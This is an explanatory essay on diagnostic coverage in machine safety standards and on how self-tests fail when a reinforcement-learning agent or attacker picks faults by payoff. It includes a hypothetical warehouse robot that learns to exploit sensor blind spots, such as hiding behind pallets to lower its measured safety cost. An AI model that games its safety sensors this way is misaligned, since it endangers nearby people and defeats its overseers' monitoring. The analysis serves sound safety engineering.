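# Diagnostic coverage and built-in self-tests when an optimizing agent chooses the fault

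## What are self-tests, diagnostic coverage and safety costs?

Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of a safety system's dangerous faults that its automatic self-tests catch. Many machines that can hurt people have sensors to prevent it, such as a light curtain in front of a press or a proximity sensor on a vehicle that shares a floor with workers. These sensors sometimes break without anyone noticing, because a dead sensor can give the same reading as an empty room. Manufacturers build in self-tests to detect such failures.

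Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. To limit danger, designers can add a second number, the safety cost, and cap the total the agent may accumulate. This cost is easy to compute in a simulator, where the software has the position of every object. On a real machine it has to be measured with instruments, which can fail. Engineers' failure statistics are based on accidental failures, so they may be a poor guide when an agent scores better if its sensor fails in a particular way.

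### Faults, failures and tests

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. The 2010 edition is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the next one for early 2027. An early version of the definitions, IEC (1997), describes a *fault* as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do its job, and a *failure* as the end of that ability. If a sensor fails at 10:14, the failure is the event at that moment, and the fault is the state the sensor is in from then on. A fault can also exist without an earlier failure, as when the designer got the wiring wrong. Each specific way a component can go wrong is a *fault mode*, such as being stuck at one value or reading 10% high. A *fault model* is the list of fault modes that a test or an analysis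 assumes.

IEC also divides failures by origin. Random hardware failures come from wear and other degradation. The failure of a given part can't be timed in advance, but the rate across many parts is fairly predictable. Systematic failures have a definite cause, such as a specification mistake or a software bug, and only a change to the design or procedures removes them. IEC holds that their rates can't be accurately estimated because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict. Diagnostic coverage describes hardware failures, for which rates are available.

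Failures are also classed as dangerous or safe. A *dangerous failure* could leave the safety system in a hazardous state or unable to act, as when a proximity sensor is stuck on "nobody near". A Schneider Electric glossary, which takes its wording from IEC 61508, describes a *safe failure* as one that triggers the safety function spuriously, or makes that more likely, and so puts the equipment into a *safe state*. For a mobile robot, the safe state is normally standing still, so a sensor stuck on "somebody near" slows the warehouse down but hurts no one.

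A *diagnostic test* is an automatic check that equipment runs on its own parts at a set interval while in service. In a *built-in self-test*, a device tests itself and compares the result with a stored correct answer. Built-in self-tests are common in avionics, medical devices and computer chips. Only automatic tests count towards coverage, which excludes proof tests, the periodic tests that aim to return a system to an as-new condition. The IEC says a proof test should aim to find every dangerous failure, but concedes that this is hard for all but the simplest systems.

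Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. SICK's *Diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry from a maker of safety sensors, gives the same ratio. The IEC instead defines it as the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failure due to the automatic tests. The two definitions agree only if the system acts on the faults the tests find. If a test finds a stuck sensor and the robot drives on anyway, the test hasn't reduced the probability of a dangerous failure.

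In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), diagnostic coverage is one of the factors that determine the expected frequency of dangerous failure. The standard assigns a control system's safety functions to one of five "performance levels" based partly on that frequency.

The committees did not design any of this for sabotage, and they say so. The final draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2022) restricts the word "fault" to random faults and faults that come from systematic failures, and it contains no specific security measures. For the coming edition of IEC 61508's second part, IEC (2026) sets requirements on malevolent action in the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to separate security standards. IEC (2021) makes a similar division in IEC 62061, another machinery standard. This split is reasonable, but it means the diagnostic coverage percentage does not account for deliberately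 chosen faults. The published ISO standard does have a clause on minimizing the motivation to defeat safety functions, which is good practice but does not change the percentage.

### Rewards, costs and the price of cost

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against building safety into the reward as a penalty for going near a hazard. The designer cannot check before training which size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

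They recommend a separate *safety cost* with a limit on it. The formal name for this is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and the constraint adds the cost. Write r for the reward at a step and c for the cost at a step. The problem is then to find the policy that will

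maximise E[sum of r over the episode], subject to E[sum of c over the episode] ≤ d.

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. E is the expected value, the average over many episodes under that policy, and d is the *cost budget*, which a person chooses. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulation except that later steps count for less, so the definition has stayed fairly stable.

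The average in that formula doesn't show how the cost is spread across episodes. A policy that keeps clear of everyone for 39 episodes and then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth right beside a person has an average cost of 25 per episode, the same as a policy that spends 25 steps too close every time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* and propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps come in a row. Other options include limiting the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. The expected total remains the usual definition.

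To keep the agent within the budget, a common method puts a price on cost. The price is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, and the learner maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d).

The training algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it, though never past zero, while the average cost is below d. Suppose that a shortcut past a person gains 3 units of reward and adds 1 unit of cost. At λ = 2 the shortcut is worth taking, because the penalty of 2 is less than the reward gained, but at λ = 4 it isn't. If training goes well, λ settles at a value where the agent just stays within the limit d. That value equals the extra reward the agent could gain if d were one unit higher. If the agent stays well below the limit, λ falls towards zero, so a little more cost adds almost no penalty.

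Ray and colleagues tried this on Safety Gym, their set of simulated robot tasks. Averaged over 18 environments, two Lagrangian methods cut the cost rate to about a quarter of a standard unconstrained learner's and nearly kept within the budget, but they earned only 24% and 33% of its reward. Some of that loss probably reflects weak algorithms, since the constrained learners struggled to make a four-legged robot walk safely at all. Still, caution reduced reward substantially, and an agent that could lower its measured cost without keeping its distance from hazards could regain some of that reward.

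### A warehouse robot

In a made-up example, a warehouse robot earns reward for delivering goods in episodes of 1,000 steps. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which a proximity sensor registers it as too close to a person. Its average cost is 0.02 per step, or 20 per episode, which is 5 below its budget of 25.

The budget has a precedent. Ray and colleagues used d = 25 with 1,000-step episodes in all their constrained experiments, and their default cost is also 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. But 25 is only a convention among experimenters, since Safety Gym leaves the threshold to the designer. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.025 for Safety Gym's goal task, which is the same rate if it is read as cost per step, and 0.02 for the button task. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the threshold to zero for the methods it compares because it aims for almost-sure safety.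 *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has an adjustable bound, and some of its costs grow with the size of the violation instead of jumping from 0 to 1. None of these choices is evidence about what is acceptable around people, and in a real warehouse, 25 steps too close per episode could easily be far too many.

Safety Gym's simulator calculates the cost from exact positions, but the warehouse has only a proximity sensor's readings. In a *dropout*, the sensor gives no valid reading and the system registers the gap, so someone has to decide what cost to enter for those steps. In a *false reading*, the sensor gives a plausible but incorrect number, and the system enters the wrong cost without any warning.

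If the sensor fails safely, stuck on "somebody near" for a whole episode, the robot either incurs a cost of 1,000, forty times the budget, or stands still and delivers nothing. The dangerous failure, a sensor stuck on "nobody near", improves the robot's score because the cost is 0 while the deliveries continue.

Ray and colleagues discuss a general criticism of constraints that sounds similar to this one. Critics argue that someone still has to write the cost function correctly, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule against striking people should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. This seems right, but it only addresses badly written costs, and the warehouse robot's weak point is the sensor that feeds its well-written cost.

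### What counts as an optimizing agent

An *optimizing agent* is anything that selects actions by their payoff, such as a trained policy, an attacker or a firm with an emissions limit. The term does not imply an intention to deceive.

An attacker can read in the test manual what the self-test checks, then look for a harmful fault that is missing from the list. A learner rewarded for low measured cost can come to exploit such a fault without reading the manual or having anything that anyone would call a plan. Suppose the warehouse robot sometimes happens to drive close behind a tall pallet, which blocks the sensor and makes it read "nobody near". Those episodes have a lower measured cost, and perhaps faster deliveries as well. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a good score, so the robot drives behind pallets more often.

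If the self-test had caught the blockage and stopped the robot, those episodes would have scored badly and the habit would have faded. Training therefore removes the faults the tests catch and keeps the ones they miss. The attacker finds the same faults by reading. The two cases belong together because both select faults by payoff rather than in proportion to how often they occur by accident.

The learner also gets many tries. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A quirk that occurs by chance once in 1,000 episodes would appear about ten times in a run of that length, even if training did nothing to make it more common.

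An attacker and a learner differ in which gaps they can find and how fast. An attacker can choose a fault in advance and may be able to open the casing. A learner can reach only the faults that its own actions can cause or exploit, and it first has to find them by chance. Keeping the manual secret might slow the attacker down but would not hinder the learner.

Researchers who study attacks on constrained learners often assume an outside attacker. Xu and colleagues, for example, consider an outsider who learns the agent's cost and reward functions and then corrupts its observations a little more at each step. The agent is the victim of that attack, whereas the warehouse robot benefits from its false readings, and no outsider needs to be involved.

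If an agent picks faults by payoff, what does a coverage percentage show least well? And should the robot incur a *charge* against its safety budget when its sensor drops out, disagrees with a second sensor or fails its self-test? A charge here means extra safety cost for the state of the sensor alone, whether or not anyone was standing nearby.

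## How is a coverage percentage calculated, and what does it leave out?

Engineers calculate a coverage percentage from a worksheet that they fill in during a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). They go through the device part by part and record how each part can break, how often it does, and whether a self-test would catch it. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide which rows to include and what to write in them.

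### Filling in the worksheet

IEC (1999) sets out the procedure in the final draft of IEC 61508's second part. Engineers list the components and the ways each one can fail. They work out what each failure would do if the device had no diagnostic tests, and mark it safe or dangerous on that basis. Each failure mode gets a rate, often from an industry database, although IEC prefers data from the same kind of application. The engineers then estimate what fraction of each dangerous mode the tests detect. Finally they add up the rates and divide:

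DC = ΣλDD / ΣλD

DC stands for diagnostic coverage. Here λ is a failure rate, not the weight on safety cost. λD is the rate of dangerous failures in one component, λDD is the part of λD that the tests detect, and Σ means a sum over all components. Failure rates are usually given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours.

Suppose the warehouse robot's proximity sensor sends out a pulse and times the echo. Its output voltage rises with distance, and the robot's software treats zero volts as "no echo". A signal stuck high then reads as "far away" and a signal stuck low reads as "nothing there", so both are dangerous. Once a minute, a self-test switches in a target at a fixed distance. The sensor fails the test if its reading doesn't respond, or if the target's reading has moved noticeably since the previous minute. These rates are invented:

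| Fault mode | Effect on the reading | Dangerous failures (FIT) | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck high | Always "far away" | 400 | Yes |
| Stuck low | Always "no echo" | 300 | Yes |
| Open circuit | Voltage drops to zero, "no echo" | 200 | Yes |
| Fast drift | Distance grows within minutes | 90 | Yes |
| Slow bias | Distance grows over weeks | 10 | No |
| Total | | 1,000 | 990 |

Coverage is 990/1,000, or 99%. The slow bias goes undetected because it changes the reading too little in any one minute. Faults that make people seem closer than they are count as safe, so the calculation excludes them.

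This is useful for forecasting accidents. A thousand such robots running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so the fleet should have about nine dangerous sensor failures a year, with one going undetected roughly every eleven years.

Engineers often do this calculation in software. Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics* describes a tool that also calculates how much each failure mode contributes to the undetected total, so that designers know where to improve. For the proximity sensor, slow bias contributes 100% of that total.

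The failure rates are rough. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* warns that site conditions can make a component's failure rate up to three times higher or lower than the norm. If every rate in the table is three times too low, the error cancels and the percentage doesn't change, but if only the rate for slow bias is three times too low, coverage falls to 990/1,020, or 97%. The second kind of error seems quite likely, because failures that no test detects are also the least likely to be recorded in a database. IEC allows a record of past operation to count as evidence only if users detected and reported all the failures, which is hard to establish for a fault with no symptoms.

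Marking a failure safe or dangerous also takes judgement. *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a toxic gas sensor with a stated accuracy of plus or minus 2% that reads 1% too low after one bit sticks. The fault is dangerous because the alarm is now less likely to go off when it should, but an engineer could also argue that it has no effect because the reading is still within the stated accuracy. An engineer could make the same argument about slow bias in the proximity sensor, at least in its early weeks. If the engineers accept it and remove that row, coverage rises from 99% to 100% even though the sensor has not changed.

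### Coverage levels and their fault models

IEC recognises three levels of diagnostic coverage: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). Each level has a minimum fault model for each type of component. A sensor's tests need only detect stuck-at faults to qualify for 60%, but they must detect drift, oscillation and the faults in IEC's "DC (direct current) fault model" to qualify for 90%. That model covers stuck-at faults, open circuits and short circuits between signal lines.

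For sensors, the list of faults to detect is the same at 99% coverage as at 90%, so the extra nine points must come from catching the same kinds of fault more reliably. IEC therefore also limits how much coverage engineers may claim for each testing technique. They may claim only "low" coverage for watching an analogue signal for implausible values, but up to "high" for checking against a reference sensor.

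Comparing two sensors can also be rated "high", but only if the data change within the test interval. In an empty aisle, two working sensors might both report "nobody near" for an hour, and if one were stuck on that reading, the comparison would not reveal it. An agent's choice of route could therefore affect how well a comparison test detects faults.

A strict assessor could challenge the proximity sensor's 99% under these rules. IEC's compulsory list of faults includes drift with no specified rate, and slow bias is arguably slow drift. The assessor could therefore say that the tests miss a fault on the list, whatever the calculated percentage.

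IEC states that no list can cover every physical cause of failure in complex hardware, partly because the link between a fault and the resulting failure is often hard to establish. For the part of a processor that decodes and executes instructions, the 99% entry reads "No definite failure assumption", so engineers have no list to work from.

Carmakers use similar numbers for a slightly different quantity. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from A, the least demanding level, to D. Ansys gives the standard's targets for the "single-point fault metric" as 90% at level B, 97% at level C and 99% at level D. Analog Devices compares this metric to IEC's *safe failure fraction*, which gives credit for safe failures as well as detected ones:

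safe failure fraction = (ΣλS + ΣλDD) / (ΣλS + ΣλD)

λS is the rate of safe failures. Take a device with 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures, of which its tests detect 600, and another 1,000 FIT of safe failures. Its diagnostic coverage is 60% but its safe failure fraction is 80%. A designer could once raise the second figure without improving any test, by counting circuitry that had nothing to do with the safety function and whose failures were all harmless. Analog Devices explains that IEC added a category of "no effect" failures in 2010 to stop this. So the committee has already had to patch one of these percentages against people who might optimise it.

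### Proof tests

Diagnostic coverage can rise while *proof-test coverage* falls. Proof-test coverage is the share of the failures missed by the automatic tests that a manual proof test then finds. exida, the company that developed the FMEDA technique, compares two products, each with 100 FIT of dangerous failures. In the first, the automatic tests detect only 10 FIT and a manual test finds 72 of the other 90, so proof-test coverage is 80%. In the second, the automatic tests detect 90 FIT, including most of what the manual test would have found. The same manual test therefore finds only 2 of the remaining 10, and proof-test coverage is 20%. The second product is still better, because the two kinds of test together miss 8 FIT, compared with 18 in the first.

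The 61508 Association calls failures that neither kind of test finds *residual* failures. They last until someone replaces the part. For a failure with rate λ and a test every T hours, the average probability that the fault is present is about λT/2, because a failure occurs on average halfway between tests. If a yearly proof test catches the proximity sensor's slow bias, that probability is about 0.00004. If no test catches it and the sensor stays in service for ten years, it is about 0.0004. Both probabilities are small for a fault that occurs by accident. Diagnostic coverage and the FMEDA table are the same in both cases.

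### The next edition, and standards for AI

The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably keep this method. The voting draft of the second part, from IEC (2025), keeps the table of faults and the annex on calculating coverage, and it adds a clause of requirements for diagnostic functions. The table's title referred in 1999 to faults "to be detected" and now refers to faults "to be assumed" when engineers quantify random failures. Voting on the final text closed on November 13, 2026.

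The first part of the new edition (IEC, 2026) clarifies how the scope treats artificial intelligence, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance. Part of that guidance is already available in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The warehouse robot belongs in the last group. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, says the series' scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, in April 2026.

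The machinery standards also let designers leave out a fault if they can justify treating it as too unlikely to consider. This is called a *fault exclusion*, and the draft of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) includes new guidance on it. Exclusions make sense for accidents, because nobody could finish an analysis that included every conceivable fault. But the list of faults is then missing some that designers chose to exclude, as well as those they overlooked.

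### The chance that the assumptions hold

The 99% in the worksheet is the probability that the tests catch a dangerous fault, given that the fault is on the list. How likely the fault is to be on the list is a separate matter. David Powell, a French computer scientist, called this second quantity *assumption coverage* in a 1992 paper. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates the relation as

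Pr(property holds) = Pr(property holds | X) × Pr(X) + ε.

X is the set of assumptions the designers made, and the vertical bar means "given that". The last term, ε, covers the cases in which the assumptions are false and the system works anyway. For fault detection, the same relation becomes

total coverage = c × p + l × (1 − p).

Total coverage is c × p + l × (1 − p), where c is the coverage of listed faults, p is the share of dangerous failures that are on the list, and l is the share of unlisted failures that the tests happen to catch. The formula needs no further assumptions, because every dangerous failure is either on the list or off it. Total coverage exceeds c × p only by the unlisted failures that the tests catch by chance.

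Suppose the proximity sensor has another 50 FIT of dangerous failures that nobody listed, such as a cracked lens that bends the pulse over people's heads. Then p is 1,000/1,050, or 95.2%, and c × p is 94.3%. If the tests happen to catch 15 of those 50 FIT, total coverage is 95.7%. The worksheet gives 99% either way. Unless the tests catch some unlisted failures by luck, even perfect tests for the listed faults could not raise total coverage above 95.2%, so the designers would gain more by finding the missing rows than by improving the existing tests.

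The worksheet can't be used to calculate p because it contains only listed faults. Also, p describes accidental faults, and it would be lower for an agent that chose faults because they were not on the list.

Assuming the worst is not always the right choice for designers, as Powell's example of computers that back each other up shows. If computers fail only by crashing, two are enough to survive one failure. If a failed computer might send arbitrary wrong messages instead, surviving one failure takes four. Powell assumes a ten-hour mission and computers that each fail on average once in five years. If 99% of failures are crashes, the pair fails in about 5 missions per million in his model, because a single failure other than a crash defeats it, while the group of four fails in about 0.3 per million. Adding a third computer to the pair, still on the assumption that failures are crashes, raises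 the pair's figure to about 7 per million, because one more machine can fail in some other way.

But if 99.99% of failures are crashes, the pair fails only about 0.1 times per million missions, and the simpler design is more reliable than the group of four. A more general fault model raises assumption coverage but requires more hardware, which adds more failures. Which design is better depends on the share of failures that are crashes, which the designers may have to guess.

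Kopetz (2004) recommends a "never-give-up" strategy, a fallback that starts when the fault assumptions don't hold. That seems sensible, but something has to detect the violation first, and a proximity sensor with a slowly growing bias still reports plausible distances.

### Silent data corruption in processors

Processors give some idea of how incomplete a fault model can be when faults are purely accidental. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip produces a wrong result, but the program finishes without an error message. The main evidence comes from tests manufacturers run on chips before shipping them. These are not diagnostic tests in IEC's sense, because the chips aren't yet in service, but many of them rely on fault models in the same way.

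*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on chips in Google's data centres. Google estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that escapes testing and matters at some point in the chip's life, and that around 1,000 of those corrupt data silently. The industry expects 100 to 500 such defective chips per million, or fewer. Across eleven computing platforms, between 318 and 1,857 chips per million silently corrupted data, with no clear improvement over four generations. The trend is hard to read because defects in newer platforms have had less time to appear. Google regards the counts as lower bounds because its tests miss some defective chips.

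These figures are defects per million chips, and we can't convert them into a coverage percentage without knowing how many defective chips the factories caught. The 5,000 is an estimate, because most of the replaced chips never got a full diagnosis. Still, rounding is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between the target and the result. Errors also aren't especially rare on a defective chip. Among processors known to corrupt data on two platforms, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks of continuous checking.

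Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the defective machines of one widely used server platform. Tests in the last few days before deployment found 12%, and tests after deployment found 29%. System health monitoring, which looks for suspicious events such as crashes, found another 49%, and checks that software engineers had built into critical services found 10%. So 59% of the machines were found outside the dedicated tests.

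Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the vendors for detailed analysis, and chooses the ones that look most informative. In 36% of those cases, the vendor found nothing wrong. In 18%, it found a gap in its tests and closed it, and in 10% it knew of a gap but had not managed to write a working test. Another 29% were early-life failures, chips that now failed tests they had once passed, which is evidence of degradation and not evidence against the fault model. The remaining 7% were damaged on the way. The sample isn't random, so these shares shouldn't be applied to the whole fleet, but the 28% with acknowledged gaps are examples of defects that the tests were not built to catch.

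This may be partly because many defects don't behave like the faults in the models. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that repeats instructions within a running program and compares the results, which should always match on a sound chip if the inputs are the same. The Stanford and Google team ran the modified programs on more than 3,000 servers that were suspected or known to be defective, and detected 100 defective ones. The new checks detected 39% more defective servers than the programs' original checks, which tested only the final output.

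That result depends on defects being inconsistent, so that an instruction goes wrong in one context and right in another. A chip that always gave the same wrong answer would pass this check, but it is easier for a factory to catch because the error shows up in any context. The defects that manufacturing tests miss therefore tend to be inconsistent, even though nobody chose them. Of the defective servers that Vavelidou and colleagues analysed, only one produced errors in tests of a single instruction. The others produced errors only in longer sequences, in some cases whole programs.

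Even a stuck-at fault can behave this way. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a processor in which one signal was stuck indicating that an instruction's input was ready. The first of two identical multiplications ran before the correct value arrived and used a zero instead. The second ran after the value arrived and gave the right answer. A self-test that checked only the second multiplication would have passed the processor, even though the fault was permanent and of a type on every standard list.

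In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that such faults produce in a graphics processor of the kind used to train language models. They injected stuck-at faults into a detailed simulation and ran 63 small test programs, using more than three million simulator hours. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced an infinity or an invalid number, so a simple check for impossible values would miss almost all of them. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed a single bit, so engineers who test software by flipping one bit at a time are testing the less common case. Because the study starts from stuck-at faults, it clarifies what those faults do to a program's output but doesn't establish how many real defects are of that kind.

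## What happens to coverage when an agent chooses the fault?

The proximity sensor's 99% is a weighted average. Each fault mode in the worksheet has a chance of detection, which is 1 for four of them and 0 for slow bias, and the accidental failure rates supply the weights. An agent that chooses faults has weights of its own. Write q_i for how often it chooses fault i, and c_i for the chance that the tests detect that fault. Coverage under selection is then

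Σ q_i c_i.

If an agent chose faults in proportion to their failure rates, coverage would equal ordinary diagnostic coverage. With the same sensor and tests, coverage would be 80% if the agent chose the five faults equally often, and zero if it always chose slow bias. A robot also counts as choosing a fault if its training happens to favour routes on which the sensor misreads.

The sum can't fall below the smallest c_i among the faults the agent can reach, and the agent gets it that low by putting all its weight on that fault. So a single reachable fault that escapes every test makes the worst case zero.

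The improvement that most raises coverage of accidental faults may not be the one that most raises worst-case coverage. If engineers added a check that caught slow bias 30% of the time, diagnostic coverage would rise only from 99% to 99.3%, but worst-case coverage would rise from 0 to 30%. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar difference when they worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. In their model, the best policy against chance concentrates the money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

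### How much selection does it take?

Most agents fall somewhere between pure accident and free choice. A simple way to describe this range is to give fault i a weight of λ_i·exp(βu_i), where λ_i is the accidental failure rate, u_i is the agent's gain from the fault, and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the gains have no influence. As β grows, the faults with the largest gains make up a larger share of the total weight.

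Let slow bias pay 1 and the other four faults pay 0, since the self-test catches those and stops the robot. Coverage under selection is then

990 / (990 + 10e^β).

| β | Weight of slow bias, relative to accident | Coverage under selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 93% |
| 4 | 55 | 64% |
| 4.6 | 99 | 50% |
| 6 | 403 | 20% |
| 9.2 | about 9,800 | 1% |

The 50% point is at β = ln 99, where selection makes slow bias 99 times more common relative to the other faults, exactly offsetting its rarity.

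β may be easier to picture as accumulated training. If each update to the policy makes slow bias 1% more common relative to the other faults, coverage falls to 50% after 462 updates and to 1% after 924. Better tests delay this, but not by much. If the tests missed only 1 FIT in 1,000 (99.9% diagnostic coverage), coverage under selection would fall to 50% after 694 updates. Each further tenfold cut in undetected failures adds only about 230 updates.

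The exponential form is a modelling choice, and a real learner might follow a different curve. One justification for it is that the same weights result if an agent maximises its average payoff minus a penalty for departing from the accidental frequencies. The penalty is the relative entropy (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) divided by β, so a larger β means a smaller penalty for the same departure.

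Measuring β on a real machine would be hard. Engineers could compare how often a fault occurs under the trained policy with how often it occurs by accident, but the automatic tests miss the fault that engineers most need to count. They would have to count it through manual proof tests or by having someone watch the robot.

### Random faults and selected faults in a driving system

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) directly compared randomly chosen faults with deliberately selected ones. They inserted faults into two industrial self-driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu, and counted a fault as hazardous if it left the simulated car with a stopping distance at least as long as the clear space around it.

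Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards. Of the single-bit errors, 1.93% corrupted a command to the car without warning, but the software recovered every time. Another 7.35% of injections crashed or froze the system, and the researchers expected backup systems to handle those failures.

They then built a statistical model of how an error in one part of the software affects the car's motion, and used it to pick faults from a list of 98,400. Trying the whole list would have taken 615 days. With the model, they picked 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them turned out to be hazardous.

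The random runs used milder faults, which probably explains some of this contrast. The 460 hazards are 0.47% of the list, so 5,000 uniform draws should have hit about 23 of them, but the random runs hit none. Many of those runs flipped single bits, whereas the faults on the list pushed a module's output to its minimum or maximum value. Still, a safety engineer who saw only the random results would have had little reason to worry.

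The search also selected when to inject the fault. The hazards arose in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one of those scenes, another car changed lanes and cut the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, and the injector then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The same fault might have done nothing at most other moments. A worksheet can't represent this choice of timing because it has one row per fault mode and no column for when the fault occurs.

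Wiersma and Pareja examined two automotive microcontrollers rated for level D of ISO 26262, the standard's strictest safety level. They found that the safety mechanisms did not adequately protect the chips against deliberately injected faults, and concluded that manufacturers need additional countermeasures. The rating is about accidental faults, so this isn't a failure of the rating, but a buyer could easily read "highest level" as covering deliberate faults too.

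### What limits the collapse

Coverage falls only if the agent finds the fault, can cause it and gains from it. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

The warehouse robot cannot short-circuit its own wiring, so that fault keeps its accidental rate no matter how much the robot would gain from it. The robot can choose where to drive, which may be enough to put a pallet in front of the sensor or dust on its lens. An attacker with a screwdriver can do far more. An agent's reach is therefore a matter of degree. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (2023), a paper on placing sensors in networks, gives each component a level that represents the effort an adversary needs to target it. The operator then tries to raise the lowest expected level.

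A robot can exploit some faults that it cannot cause. For example, if an ageing part biases the sensor, a robot that is still learning can start to pass closer to people. The fault then does more harm each time it occurs, even though it occurs no more often than before.

Rare quirks are hard for a learner to discover. If a quirk turns up by chance once in 100,000 episodes, a training run of 10,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The same problem affects people who use learners to find faults. *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (2024) describes how a learner that searches for bugs goes back to random exploration if most episodes earn it no reward. Faults that need a long sequence of unrewarded steps may therefore stay hidden. But this difficulty gives little protection to a large fleet, because a hundred robots that each ran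 10,000 episodes and pooled their experience would meet the quirk about ten times.

An agent's choice of fault also depends on what it can discover. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two attack plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Without defences, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget on defending against it.

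But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it learns B will fail and switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they led to the wrong decision because they left out what the attacker would learn before acting.

The same problem applies to any estimate of q_i. Brown and Cox also point out that an attacker who reads the defender's risk ranking can make it wrong, for instance by avoiding whatever the defender ranks as most likely. Designers use a ranking of undetected faults to decide what to fix, and that ranking would be just as useful to someone looking for a fault to exploit.

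A false "nobody near" reading benefits the robot only if measured cost is limiting what it does. A robot that stays well within its cost budget gains almost nothing by hiding a few unsafe steps. If the owner cuts the budget from 25 to 10, the penalty on cost rises and the same false reading becomes useful. A stricter safety budget therefore gives the robot more incentive to cause false readings. This suggests checking the instruments again whenever someone tightens the budget, rather than keeping the budget lax.

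Together these conditions give a short list to audit: the undetected faults that are both reachable and profitable. For the warehouse robot, with invented entries and a budget tight enough to matter, the sorting might look like this:

| Fault | Do the tests catch it? | Can the robot cause it? | Does it lower measured cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector shaken loose on a ramp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
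| Bias from an ageing part | No | No | Yes |
| Bias from dust in one aisle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pallet blocking the view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sunlight read as "somebody near" | No | Yes | No |

The dust and the pallet belong on the list. Neither has its own row in the original worksheet, which sorts faults by their effect on the signal rather than by who could cause them. The pallet may not even count as a component failure, since the sensor is working properly.

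### Choosing tests at random

Tests take time, so a device may be able to run only some of them in each cycle. For example, a device might have three equally harmful possible faults, each with its own perfect test, but time for only one test per cycle. If it always runs the same test, an agent that knows this picks one of the other faults, so the worst-case detection rate is 0. If it picks a test uniformly at random, the detection rate is 1/3 whichever fault the agent picks.

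No other mix does better, because the three probabilities add up to 1. If one is above 1/3, another must be below it, and the agent can choose that fault. Against the uniform mix, the agent can't push detection below 1/3. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The pair of uniform choices is its *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

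Researchers have studied this game mostly for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a manufacturer who inserts one type of Trojan and a buyer who can test for only some types. Both sides randomise so that the other can't guess their choice, and a manufacturer who gets caught is fined. *Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types Under Cognitive Biases* (Nan and Brahma) adds tests that sometimes fail. When all types do equal damage and the classes of Trojan are the same size, both sides still choose uniformly among the classes, even if they misjudge probabilities as people tend to.

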